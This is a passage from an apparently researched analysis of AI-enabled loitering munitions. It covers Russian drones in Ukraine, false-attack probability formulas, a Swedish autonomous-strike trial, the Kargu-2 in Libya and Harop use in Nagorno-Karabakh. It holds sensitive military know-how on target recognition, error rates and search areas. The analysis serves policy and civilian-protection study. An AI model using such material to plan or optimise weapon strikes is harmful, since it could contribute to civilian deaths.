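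What the software decided is less certain. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the aircraft towards a particular place. Meduza reports that an operator is thought to enter a target such as a petrol station, and that the drone then picks out something there by itself, such as a propane tank. If the station was the target, a person chose it and the software chose only where to hit it, but if the tank was the target, the software chose it. The second reading fits the ICRC's definition better, because a drone that looks for propane tanks in general is applying a generalised target profile.

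On that reading, no human approved the attack, but the search area was tiny, perhaps a single forecourt. The Harpy also attacks without human approval, but it may search a far larger area for hours. Headlines about a drone that "chose its own target" do not convey this difference.

The strike itself adds little evidence about target recognition. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, so the deaths do not show which object the software had selected, or whether it had selected one yet. Dubow (2026) writes that this "may be the first case" of Russia using such a drone, a more cautious claim than the title of the opinion article, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*.

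Ukrainian officials showed the New York Times reporters two other wrecks, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. This is the closest any of these Russian drones has come to an independent check, though it covers the hardware more than the code. Ukraine had found similar wrecks before 6 July and says Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, which makes it unlikely that the drone was a one-off.

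### When a one-way attack drone becomes a loitering munition

Like the Shahed-136, the basic Geran does not search for targets. Image navigation helps it stay on its preprogrammed route, and terminal guidance may help it hit more precisely, but it becomes a loitering munition only if it can look for a target whose position nobody entered beforehand. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* explains that this would matter so much for the Shahed type because it could search a defined area for a long time, hundreds of miles from its launcher, while small loitering munitions with operators reach only about a dozen miles.

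With a radio link, an operator could also use a Geran's camera to look for a target, as with a Harop. The Molfar study points out that this requires satellites or a chain of relays, and that without them a long-range drone can attack only known coordinates. According to the study, this is why Russia is working on software that can find moving targets in a given area. Jamming is another incentive. CSIS cites a Ukrainian Air Force official's claim that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

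Reports from December 2026 suggest that some drones may have crossed this line. The Ukrainian site Vlasti.net (2026), summarising the Financial Times, reports that Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, said that a jammed drone running the standard program keeps searching "while it has fuel", and that one running another program strikes anywhere. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be* (Stanovych, 2026) emphasises the second behaviour.

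A drone programmed to search until its fuel runs out is a loitering munition whose loiter time is limited only by its endurance. If it searches from wherever the jamming left it, its search area has no fixed boundary either. A drone programmed to strike anywhere does not search, so it remains a one-way attack drone and is even less discriminating. Both descriptions of the programming come from Beskrestnov's statements, and no published code supports them.

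Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December had autonomous guidance, and that analysts suspect Russia of using daytime raids to train and calibrate such systems. "Autonomous guidance" could mean image navigation alone. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that the HUR classes one version of the Geran-5 as a small cruise missile. A cruise missile normally flies to a target that planners chose before launch, so the label fits the older way of using the Geran better than the one Beskrestnov describes.

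### The interests of those who examine the wreckage

Almost all of these findings come from Ukrainian agencies or people who work with them. The HUR published its V2U description on the War&Sanctions portal, which lists foreign parts and their suppliers. Reports of an alarming weapon strengthen the case for tighter export controls. Meduza notes that Ukraine is also testing drones that select targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Ukraine may find these drones easier to justify if Russia is known to have used such weapons first.

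But Ukraine also has a strong reason to analyse the wreckage accurately, because its soldiers depend on the resulting countermeasures. Laichter reports that these take four to six months to develop, while Russia can change a drone again after two or three. A laboratory that misread the wreckage would waste much of that time. Selective publication is a greater risk than faulty analysis. The agencies may leave out findings that would show Russia what they have understood, and they have little reason to publicise an ordinary wreck.

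Another problem is that the V2U flight numbers, the Velykyi Burluk account, the remark about the Lancet, the intercepted Molniya footage and the explanation of the Kyiv drones all come from Beskrestnov. He may well be right about each of them, but the many outlets that quote him are relying on a single source.

Outside assessments are more cautious. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia as moving incrementally towards autonomous decisions. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that both armies have deployed semi-autonomous drones, but that fully autonomous ones do not yet dominate the battlefield.

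Russian makers gain from advertising what a weapon can do. When a Russian maker and Ukrainian investigators agree on a finding, it is fairly safe, because they have little interest in supporting each other's story. They agree that the Lancet carries some AI software. There is no such agreement about the V2U's choice of targets.

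## Tests and calculations of target recognition errors

Wreckage can show that a drone carried recognition software, but how often the drone would attack the wrong object depends on both the code and where it searches. A program that mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a rocket launcher might never do so over a desert, but would probably do so within minutes beside a motorway. A published error rate and a search area are therefore each of little use without the other.

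In the early 2000s, American military researchers worked out how the two combine. The US Air Force was then developing munitions that would find and attack vehicles autonomously. One was the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small powered munition meant to search for ground targets and choose among them with its own sensor. It never entered service, which fits SIPRI's account that the Air Force was reluctant to own weapons it could not control at all times. The calculations are still useful because they apply to any weapon that searches, attacks the first object it identifies as a target and destroys itself in the attack.

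### The false-attack formula

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, uses "false target" for anything that could fool the recognition software, for example because it has a similar size and shape to a real target. A false attack is an attack on such an object. The rate of false attacks, r, has two parts:

r = false targets per square kilometre × chance that the weapon attacks one it encounters

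If there is one confusable vehicle per ten square kilometres and the weapon attacks one in ten of those it encounters, r is 0.01 per square kilometre.

Jacques scatters the false targets at random. In any small patch of ground, the chance of a false attack is then r times the area of the patch. The weapon gets through the whole search area, A, without a false attack only if it gets through every patch, and multiplying those chances together gives exp(−rA). If there is no real target in the area, then:

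chance of a false attack = 1 − exp(−rA)

If r is 0.01, the chance is about 5 per cent for 5 square kilometres, 39 per cent for 50 and 99 per cent for 500.

Now suppose that one real target lies somewhere in the area, with every position equally likely. The weapon can attack it only if it has not already spent itself on something else. Averaging that chance over all positions, and multiplying by p, the probability that the software recognises the target when the sensor reaches it, gives:

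chance of attacking the target = p × (1 − exp(−rA)) ÷ (rA)

This leaves out the chance that the warhead fails. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) also derives the chance of a false attack when a real target is present. That chance is lower than in an empty area because the weapon may find the real target first. The table applies the formulas with assumed values of 0.01 for r and 0.8 for p.

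| Area searched | No target present: false attack | Target present: attack on it | Target present: false attack | Target present: no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sq km | 5% | 78% | 3% | 19% |
| 50 sq km | 39% | 63% | 25% | 12% |
| 500 sq km | 99% | 16% | 84% | 0.1% |

The software is the same in every row. When a target is present, a weapon searching the smallest area is about 27 times as likely to attack it as to attack something else. In the largest area, a false attack is about five times as likely as a correct one.

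A commander can also use this false-attack rate to limit the search area. If the commander accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of a false attack in an area that may hold no target, the weapon may search only about one square kilometre. The ten-minute Lancet search worked out earlier covered about 27 square kilometres. A weapon that searched that area with the same false-attack rate and attacked without human approval would have about a 24 per cent chance of a false attack.

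An operator who rejects nine in ten wrong targets, as in the earlier example, lowers r from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of a false attack over 50 square kilometres drops from 39 per cent to 5 per cent. On these numbers, removing the operator has the same effect as searching ten times the area. A unit that drops human approval would therefore have to cut its search area to a tenth to compensate, and halving it would be far from enough.

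Giving each weapon a small search area also does little to limit total harm if an army launches many of them. One weapon searching 500 empty square kilometres is almost certain to make a false attack, but it can make only one. A hundred weapons searching 5 square kilometres each would make nearly five false attacks on average.

### Why the rate differs from place to place

Jacques compares searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert with searching for a command van around a motorway junction. The second search has a much higher false-attack rate, even with equally good software, because many more vehicles there resemble the target.

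Civilian traffic greatly increases the risk of a false attack. Suppose a town has 100 vehicles per square kilometre that the software could confuse with a military one. The expected number of false attacks per square kilometre searched, r, stays at or below 0.01 only if the software misidentifies no more than one in 10,000 of these vehicles. If it misidentified one in 100, r would be 1, and a false attack would be almost certain within 5 square kilometres. Few civilian transmitters resemble an air-defence radar, so a radar-homing weapon can search much more ground for the same risk, provided the enemy has not set out decoy transmitters.

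A maker can measure one of the two factors that determine r, the false-attack rate. Jacques explains that testers can fly the sensor on an aircraft over known objects, without releasing a weapon, and count how often the software is wrong. The other factor, the density of false targets, depends on where the weapon will search, so no maker could publish a single rate that holds for every customer.

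Users may not know the density either. Kish and colleagues write that all the relevant figures can come from intelligence on the enemy's order of battle and from the sensor's specification. Rosario's *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (2007) likewise takes the density from "readily available battlespace intelligence". But an order of battle lists only enemy forces. It may help users estimate the number of decoys or older vehicles, but not the number of farm lorries, which changes with the time of day and the season.

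Jacques was mainly concerned with wasted munitions. In an example with a search area of 50 square kilometres, the chance of destroying the target begins to drop quickly once the false-attack rate r exceeds 0.01. With a recognition probability of 0.8 and a warhead that works 80 per cent of the time, that chance is about 50 per cent when r is 0.01 and 13 per cent when r is 0.1. Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found the false-attack rate to be the most critical factor in the success of such weapons. Reducing false attacks therefore serves an army's own interests as well as protecting civilians.

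That reason is weaker where targets are plentiful. With an average of one real target per ten square kilometres, raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the chance of attacking a real target from 88 to 44 per cent. With one target in the 50 square kilometres, the same change cuts it from 63 to 16 per cent. Attacking a crowded military area with poor software is still worthwhile, although more than half of the weapons would hit the wrong thing.

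### How certain a match has to be

Recognition software normally produces a score, and somebody decides how high the score must be before the weapon treats an object as a target. TWZ points out that an army fighting for survival might accept weak matches to get more attacks, while another using the same drone under pressure to spare civilians might require strong ones. TWZ expects terrible errors even at the strictest usable setting, but adds that human operators might be less reliable than the software.

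Kish and colleagues calculate how much caution lowers the chance of hitting the real target in one hypothetical case, in which the weapon would encounter an average of 25 false targets if it searched the whole area. When they maximise only the chance of hitting the real target, the weapon attacks it 54 per cent of the time and makes a false attack 32 per cent of the time. The software is wrong about only 2.5 per cent of the false targets it encounters, but it encounters enough of them to produce this rate of false attacks.

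Capping the chance of a false attack at 20 per cent reduces the chance of attacking the target only to 48 per cent. The main change is that the weapon attacks nothing 32 per cent of the time instead of 15. In this example, greater caution prevents few attacks on the target but wastes more munitions, which matters less if the drone is cheap.

Kish and colleagues also let the required certainty vary during the flight. Without a cap on false attacks, the best strategy is to become less and less selective, ending with what they call a "go for broke" tactic. When a weapon is about to run out of fuel, there is no benefit in holding back from a doubtful object unless the harm to whatever it hits is counted. The operator of a munition that cannot land faces a similar temptation. Varying the certainty improved the result by at most 3.4 per cent in their example, so an army would lose very little by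 keeping it fixed.

The required certainty is in effect part of the target profile, because lowering it makes the weapon treat more kinds of object as targets. A unit could widen its target profile this way without changing the list of targets, the search area or the loiter time, and people outside the unit would probably not notice.

### Decoys, car parks and repeated passes

Jacques assumes that false targets are scattered at random and independently of one another, as do Kish and colleagues. Defenders, however, put decoys where they expect an attacker to search, and design them to look like real targets. Suppose an area holds one real vehicle and one decoy, the software classifies each as a target with a probability of 0.8, and nothing else in the area can be mistaken for a target. If the weapon is equally likely to reach either first, its chance of attacking the real vehicle is 48 per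 cent, compared with 80 per cent without the decoy.

A single value of r cannot measure the danger to civilians, because an attack that harms nobody, such as one on a decoy in an empty field, counts as a false attack just as an attack on a bus does. Jacques suggests listing several kinds of non-target separately, which would let analysts estimate the expected damage to civilian vehicles.

Civilian vehicles also cluster. Suppose an area of 50 square kilometres contains five lorries that the software could confuse with a target, each with a one in ten chance of attack. The average r is 0.01, and the formula gives a 5 per cent chance of a false attack in any 5 square kilometres. But if all five lorries stand in one car park, nine of the ten 5-square-kilometre areas carry no risk, and the tenth has a 41 per cent chance of a false attack. The commander needs to know where the car park is, which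 the average does not show. The V2U attack on vehicles and people near a market in Velykyi Burluk would be an example, if software did choose the targets.

Kish and colleagues also assume that the weapon covers the area once, looking for a stationary target, whereas a loitering munition circles and may pass over the same lorry many times. If the software misidentifies a lorry because of its shape, it will probably do so on the first pass, and later passes will add little risk. If the error depends on the light or the angle, each pass adds another chance of error. Ten independent passes over 5 square kilometres carry the same risk as one pass over 50, so the true risk for parked vehicles would lie between 5 and 39 per cent. Moving traffic would raise it further because new vehicles keep arriving.

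### A second munition as a check

One way to reduce false attacks is to have a second munition confirm a target before either attacks. Jacques simulated two munitions following the same path in search of one target, with a recognition probability of 0.8. At a high false-attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometre, and with a warhead that worked half the time, requiring confirmation raised the chance of destroying the target from 14 per cent to 38 per cent. At a tenth of that rate and with a better warhead, it lowered the chance from 72 per cent to 70 per cent because the second munition sometimes rejected the real target.

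Confirmation by a second munition would protect civilians at either false attack rate, but an army that cared only about destroying targets would drop it when false attacks were rare. The benefit may also be smaller than Jacques calculates, because the calculation assumes that the two munitions make mistakes independently.

Elsewhere in the paper he shows why the errors would not be independent. In one example there are three kinds of non-target, which the software wrongly reports as targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent overall. If one munition has already made the mistake, the object probably belongs to a more confusing kind, and the chance that a second munition repeats the mistake is 14.5 per cent. Both munitions would therefore misidentify 1.45 per cent of non-targets, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

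That example covers only differences between kinds of object. Two munitions running the same software, trained on the same pictures, in the same fog would probably make the same mistakes far more often. Jacques recommends sending them in from different directions to reduce these shared errors. A person watching the video may also make mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones.

### The Swedish trial of January 2026

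In January 2026 a small drone over a snow-covered Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. The drone came from ALMA, a project of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors for cheap autonomous strike drones, and used software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. News reports of the strike appeared only in September. Internetua's *Без втручання людей* (2026) notes that BAE's press release about the three-day event at Karlskoga did not mention the strike.

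In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. People also defined the mission and its limits, and one of them pressed a button to begin. A pilot with a working radio link stood by throughout but did not step in. The drone therefore engaged its target autonomously, but within a search area that people had set and while the pilot could intervene.

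The accounts differ on how the attack ended. Internetua reports that the drone dropped explosives, while 24 Kanal's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) describes ALMA as a project for kamikaze drones. A drone that drops explosives is not a loitering munition as defined here, but its software must solve the same recognition problem.

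The trial shows that a small drone can find, rank and strike a vehicle without a person choosing it, but it provides almost no evidence of how reliably the drone can do so. A system that failed 19 times out of 20 would still produce an occasional successful demonstration, and companies tend to publicise the successes. Testers would need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a hundred attempts.

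The more important test would be whether the drone avoids attacking civilian vehicles. Published accounts mention several objects on the range but no civilian vehicles. A test with only military vehicles can show whether the drone chooses the less valuable one, but not whether it would attack a civilian one. To measure the false-attack rate, testers would have to put hundreds of civilian lookalikes, such as tractors, ambulances and lorries, in the drone's path and count the attacks.

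According to Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026), the screen in Scaleout's demonstration showed the name of a military vehicle with an identification probability of 89 per cent, after which the drone fired automatically. That figure is the software's own score for one object. It would measure accuracy only if a test of many objects with that score had shown that the software identified about 89 in 100 correctly, which would still leave about 11 in 100 misidentified. The result would hold only for conditions like those of the test, since software can give a high score to a kind of vehicle it was not trained on.

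### Fog, camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a winter test at Karlskoga in which the targets were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The drone and targets differ from those in the September reports, so this may have been a different flight. The temperature was −18 °C, and the company writes that heavy fog "challenged our object detection models".

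It gives no figure for how many vehicles the software missed or misidentified in the fog. It does report that the drone located its targets to within one or two metres, but this measures only location accuracy. A drone can locate a civilian van to the nearest metre and still misidentify it as a radar vehicle.

Scaleout acknowledges that a fixed model reflects the conditions of its training, and that Arctic surroundings, camouflage and new kinds of target make it perform worse. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells software for updating models, but the point also counts against its own demonstration.

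The formulas show that such conditions could increase false attacks as well as missed targets. Suppose fog halves the recognition probability from 0.8 to 0.4 but does not make the software more likely to attack a lookalike. Over 50 square kilometres with r at 0.01, the chance of attacking the real target falls from 63 per cent to 31 per cent. The chance of a false attack rises from 25 per cent to 32 per cent, because a weapon that fails to recognise its target keeps searching and encounters more lookalikes.

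Camouflage that hides the target completely has the same effect as having no target in the area, and the chance of a false attack rises to 39 per cent. An army that hides its tanks well thus increases the danger to nearby civilian traffic, at least from weapons that attack without human approval. If the software was not trained on the local make of lorry and misidentifies twice as many of them, r doubles to 0.02 and the chance of a false attack in an area of this size with no target is 63 per cent.

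Scaleout proposes retraining the software in the field. Drones record what they detect, and units train the model on their own data, then share the updates but not the pictures. Its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, told reporters that updating algorithms within a day or a single operation gives a lasting advantage. 24 Kanal reports that a model trained in a desert could adapt to a city within a day.

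Training updates on local records might well reduce errors, since software trained on local lorries should recognise them. But every update also produces an untested model, and a series of 300 attempts would be out of date before it was finished. A lorry wrongly recorded as a rocket launcher could cause the next version to make the same mistake, unless a person checks the records first. The company also advertises that when one battalion encounters a new type of target, every other unit's software learns to detect it. An update would then widen the other units' target profiles, perhaps without their commanders having decided to do so.

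### Why a hit rate does not measure wrong choices

Drone makers and armies talk about hit rates more often than false attacks. In Ukraine, hit rates are usually for terminal guidance, because AI systems there typically do not find, select and attack targets by themselves, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. These rates are the share of attacks in which the drone reached the object its operator had chosen.

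A hit rate depends on whether the total includes drones lost before they lock on to a target. If a unit launches 100 drones, loses 40 to jamming before anyone has chosen a target, and hits with 48 of the remaining 60, its hit rate is 48 per cent of launches or 80 per cent of locked-on attacks. A company selling guidance software has an incentive to quote the second figure.

Neither figure depends on whether the chosen objects were lawful targets. Suppose operators lock on to 100 vehicles, ten of which are civilian vans they have mistaken for military vehicles. With a hit rate of 80 per cent, the drones hit 72 military vehicles and eight vans. If better guidance raises the rate to 95 per cent, they hit 85 or 86 military vehicles and nine or ten vans. One hit in ten is still on a civilian van, and more people in the vans are killed because more vans are hit.

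A hit rate may also include attacks in which the weapon lost its chosen tank and struck another, or in which the software chose the target. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone in Ukrainian service that can identify a target from a stored set, lock on and complete the attack, with or without a pilot. A single hit rate for all its flights would combine attacks on targets the pilots chose with any on targets the software chose.

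Hit rates can also mislead because they leave out the harm caused by misses. A hit rate would count the Molniya that struck a wall in Zaporizhzhia as a failure and omit the three deaths it caused.

To measure wrong target choices, someone would have to establish what each weapon actually struck, including in attacks that missed, and compare it with what the operator or the software had identified as the target. The weapon's camera provides poor evidence for this, because the image that misled the operator or the software is usually the last one it sends.

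## Reported use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and South Asia

In late May 2021, news outlets began reporting that a drone in Libya might have been the first to hunt people without human control. The stories were all based on two sentences in a 548-page UN document. The drone was the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM.

### What the UN Panel wrote about the Kargu-2

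In early 2020 the Government of National Accord, based in Tripoli, was at war with the forces of Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supported the government with drones, air defences and military advisers, despite a UN arms embargo. The government announced an offensive on 27 March. According to paragraph 63 of the final report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the embargo, guns and rocket launchers struck Haftar's tanks and heavy artillery during the offensive. The panel reported that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", together with other loitering munitions, then "hunted down" supply convoys and retreating soldiers.

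In its next sentence, which made headlines, the Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator. It called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

Many readers took more from this wording than it supports. The "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger drone with a human operator hit any given convoy. The second sentence describes the weapons' programming, and a weapon that does not require a radio link may still have one. The Panel did not state that any Kargu-2 attacked while out of contact with its operator.

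An attack without a data link is not necessarily an autonomous engagement. Bode and Watts quote a 2018 video in which STM offers "fire-and-forget" attacks once the operator has entered the target's coordinates. A Kargu-2 sent to a parked lorry's coordinates needs no further contact with the operator, but a person has chosen the lorry. The word "find" in the Panel's phrase suggests that the weapon also looked for its target, which would be much closer to what the Harpy does. But the Panel introduced the phrase with "in effect", so it may be the Panel's own summary and not a description of a setting anyone had seen.

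### Mode, deaths and proof

The Panel did not state which mode the Kargu-2s flew in. It also gave no date, place or number for their attacks, and did not describe any strike from start to finish.

The UN Panel did not report that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Many accounts cite "significant casualties", a phrase from paragraph 64 of its report, and Brookings applies it to an attack on a convoy. In the report, the phrase refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, which "suffered significant casualties" under attack from drones and autonomous weapons. People may well have died in those vehicles and in the convoys. A news story from the time, preserved by the AI Incident Database, noted that the report did not mention casualties from the drone and that the UN declined to comment.

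The evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya is stronger than the evidence about how it was used. The Panel lists it among the arms that Turkey transferred to the government's side and gives the date of identification as 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The Panel's job was to document such transfers, which break the embargo whatever mode the weapon operates in. Paragraph 63 cites no source specifically for the claim about programming. A footnote to the wider account of the campaign lists sources including confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, academic studies and social media commentary, but an outsider cannot tell which of these the claim came from.

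The same list includes an IAI Harpy, which the Panel identified on 6 April 2020 and which attracted far less attention. The Panel named no state as responsible for it and described no attack. If the government's side launched a Harpy at a radar, that attack would fit "fire, forget and find" better than anything known about the Kargu-2. The "other loitering munitions" in paragraph 63 might include it, though a Harpy could not have hunted lorries or soldiers on foot. It would not explain all the Pantsir losses either. The Panel reports losses even when Pantsir crews relied on cameras instead of radar, which would give a radar-homing seeker no signal to follow.

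A Polish Warmate was also present in Libya but may never have been used. A photograph from April 2020 showed its fuselage, and the manufacturer confirmed the identification. A Polish defence magazine thought it had been damaged before it could be launched. Bode and Watts could not establish who had it.

Experts disagreed about how much to infer from the Panel's wording. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge that quotes two of them. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that machine-learning software was used in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but saw no proof that it had been. McDonald also pointed out that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard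 to attribute any loss to one weapon. Kallenborn said that "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," and the same problem applies to most of these weapons.

### The Turkish denials

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, responded in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed a button. The EurAsian Times also reported this emphasis on a person pressing a button. In remarks quoted by Bode and Watts, Güleryüz added that STM's AI was used mostly for navigation and for "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". By the company's own account, then, the software could pick out a person, and the need for an operator to push the button prevented the drone from attacking autonomously.

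According to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said such an attack was impossible because the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. His claim is about rules, and it covers only Turkish units. The Panel described an offensive by Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers but did not specify who operated the Kargu-2s, and Demir's assurance would not apply if the crews were Libyan.

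Neither denial came with evidence such as mission logs or a demonstration to outsiders. But the Panel had not published evidence for its claim either, and STM could hardly disprove the claim when the Panel had given no date or place.

### How STM changed its description

Before the UN report, STM had advertised a more independent weapon. At the Kargu-2's launch, Army Recognition (2017) reported that the weapon could operate "in autonomous or manual modes to neutralize threats". The product text in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) lists the targets as "vehicle, person etc." and describes an "autonomous and precise hit". sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) still used the phrase about two modes in November, eight months after the Libyan offensive began.

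By the following summer, STM had changed its description of the Kargu. In a July press release about its first export contract for the drone, STM (2021) wrote under the heading "Fully human-controlled Operations" that the Kargu's autonomy was limited to navigation. In *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, a brochure from the same year, STM wrote that the operator "fully" performs the strike. The company also stopped calling the Kargu an "autonomous" attack drone.

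The revision was incomplete, as the brochure still lists an automatic target recognition system and offers an optional radio-homing payload for the Kargu. The Kargu's specifications include both "Automatic Target Selection" and "User-Assisted Target Selection In The Air". If user-assisted selection is a separate feature, automatic selection presumably works without the user's help. Automatic selection goes well beyond navigation, but its listing does not prove that the Kargu would attack the selected target without approval.

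### Whether the weapon or only the wording changed

STM may have changed the Kargu by adding a compulsory confirmation step. The company wrote that it had upgraded the drone in response to users' feedback, and the advertised range and endurance rose from 5 km and ten minutes at the 2017 launch to up to 10 km and 30 minutes by 2021. Adding a confirmation step would probably have been much easier than tripling the endurance. If STM did add one, the human control advertised in 2021 could be genuine but would be little evidence of how the Kargu-2s in Libya worked, because STM had built those when it was still advertising an autonomous mode. Güleryüz's denial, as quoted, was in the present tense, so it may not apply to those earlier drones.

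Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed only how it described the drone. They point to the timing, just after the UN report had drawn worldwide attention, and conclude that STM no longer considered it appropriate to call the drone autonomous. Their explanation is more convincing, because a company that had just made its weapon safer would normally say so, and STM announced no new safeguard even though announcing one then would have helped it greatly.

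If STM changed its wording but not the weapon, either the old or the new description was wrong. STM may have exaggerated before 2021, using "autonomous" for a drone that flew to entered coordinates or followed a target its operator had marked. Or it may have understated the weapon's abilities afterwards, when autonomy had become an embarrassment. Bode and Watts take the old advertisements fairly literally and find that the denial contradicts them. But other makers use "autonomous" loosely, so exaggeration before 2021 seems at least as likely as understatement afterwards.

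STM has become bolder again in its more recent publications. STM (2025) released footage in July 2025 of six Kargus attacking together. They detect a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers, and the swarm "automatically splits", with three drones diving at the soldiers and three at the vehicle. STM writes that each aircraft can make its own decisions without a central command unit. It does not mention an operator's approval, though it calls the targets "designated", which could mean a person had picked them beforehand. In January 2026 STM was again advertising the Kargu as equipped with artificial intelligence.

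The roles of drone and operator are clearer in the most recent version of the radio-homing payload. According to STM's *KARGU* brochure, the drone can "autonomously detect any RF-emitting targets", meaning anything that emits radio waves, and attacks them "under man-in-the-loop control". Examples of these targets include air defences, jammers and the controllers of FPV drones, which are small aircraft that a pilot flies by live video. In July 2025, STM (2025) announced that it had field-tested the payload against FPV drone threats.

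A pilot usually holds the controller or sits close to it, so its signal leads to a person, unlike the signal of an air-defence radar. Taken literally, "any" emitter would also include civilian radios, such as a taxi's. STM has widened the class of targets it advertises while keeping human approval in the text, and the operator has to do much more to tell one emitter from another.

### Retreating soldiers and the limits in Libya

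In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues that the important legal questions are whether the drone could tell lawful targets from protected people and whether commanders used it where it could do so. He argues that the debate about the first death caused by a robot misses these questions. Nasu thinks a commander could largely solve the problem of civilians by restricting the weapon to an area where none are expected.

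Restricting the search area does not protect soldiers inside it who are wounded or trying to surrender. Retreating soldiers remain lawful targets, but it is illegal to attack those who have surrendered or can no longer fight. Nasu suggests that software might detect that a man has thrown away his rifle, but doubts that it could recognise an unconscious man or one with internal injuries. If Kargu-2s did pursue a beaten force without human approval, they did so when wounded or surrendering soldiers were most likely to be among the targets. Nasu sees no need for a person to judge each target at the moment of attack, provided the conditions are strict enough. That position is reasonable for attacks on tanks in an empty desert, but less so for attacks on fleeing soldiers.

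The size of the area the Kargu-2s searched in Libya is unknown, but their batteries kept the search short. By the 2017 figures, a Kargu-2 that flew 5 km at its top speed of 72 km/h would have had just under six minutes of flight left. By the later figures, one that flew 10 km at the same speed would have had about 22 minutes left. Even the longer time is a small fraction of the time a Harpy has. Bode and Watts found no sign that anyone used loitering munitions in populated areas of Libya.

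The reported targets, vehicles and soldiers, were among those STM had advertised since 2018, so there is no evidence that users widened the target class. Whether they loosened the requirement for human approval is unknown. Turkey had earlier deployed the Kargu-2 along its border with Syria, but nobody has published how its crews approved attacks there, so the use in Libya can't be compared with earlier practice. If the weapons did attack on their own, STM was already advertising that capability, and the requirement for human approval would have been loose from the start.

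### The bus in Nagorno-Karabakh, 2016

In April 2016 fighting broke out between Azerbaijani and Armenian forces over Nagorno-Karabakh, and footage appeared online that seemed to show an Azerbaijani Harop in flight. Armenian defence ministry spokesman Artsrun Hovhannisyan said a Harop had struck a bus carrying Armenian military volunteers, killing seven. Bode and Watts describe this as the suspected first use of a loitering munition in combat. They also quote a suggestion that the seven may have been the first people killed by a "killer robot", but find this hard to assess without details of the strike.

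The target makes that suggestion unlikely. A bus does not emit radar signals, so a radar-homing seeker, which the standard Harop probably lacks, could not have found it. Nobody has shown that the Harop of 2016 had software that could recognise vehicles in its camera image. The simplest explanation is that an operator saw the bus on the screen and chose it, as IAI's description of the weapon suggests.

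The strike is no less troubling if a person chose the target. A bus is normally a civilian vehicle, and this one was a lawful target only because of the people in it. The operator may have known who they were from other intelligence, seen uniformed men get on, or merely seen a bus on a road near the front and guessed. A person probably approved the strike in any of these cases, but the approval would have been much better founded in the first two than in the third.

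IAI originally designed the Harop to attack air-defence radars, but it markets the weapon against so many kinds of target that a bus carrying soldiers falls within its stated purpose. Azerbaijan is not known to have used the Harop in combat before this strike, so the strike serves as a baseline for its later use. The account of the strike comes from one of the warring parties. It is unknown how long the Harop had been circling or over what area.

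### Biplanes as bait, 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia fought a much larger war from 27 September to 10 November 2020. By then, Azerbaijan had 50 Harop, 80 Orbiter 1K and 100 SkyStriker loitering munitions, according to SIPRI estimates that Bode and Watts reproduce. Armenia had a type of its own, the HRSH, which seems to have achieved little.

The Harop's best-documented role was against air defences. A video from October 2020 appears to show one destroying a radar from an S-300, a long-range Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile system. According to the analyst Joël Postma, Azerbaijan converted old Soviet An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them within range of the Armenian defences. When the defenders tracked and engaged the biplanes, the Harop "picked up the radar signal" and dived at its source.

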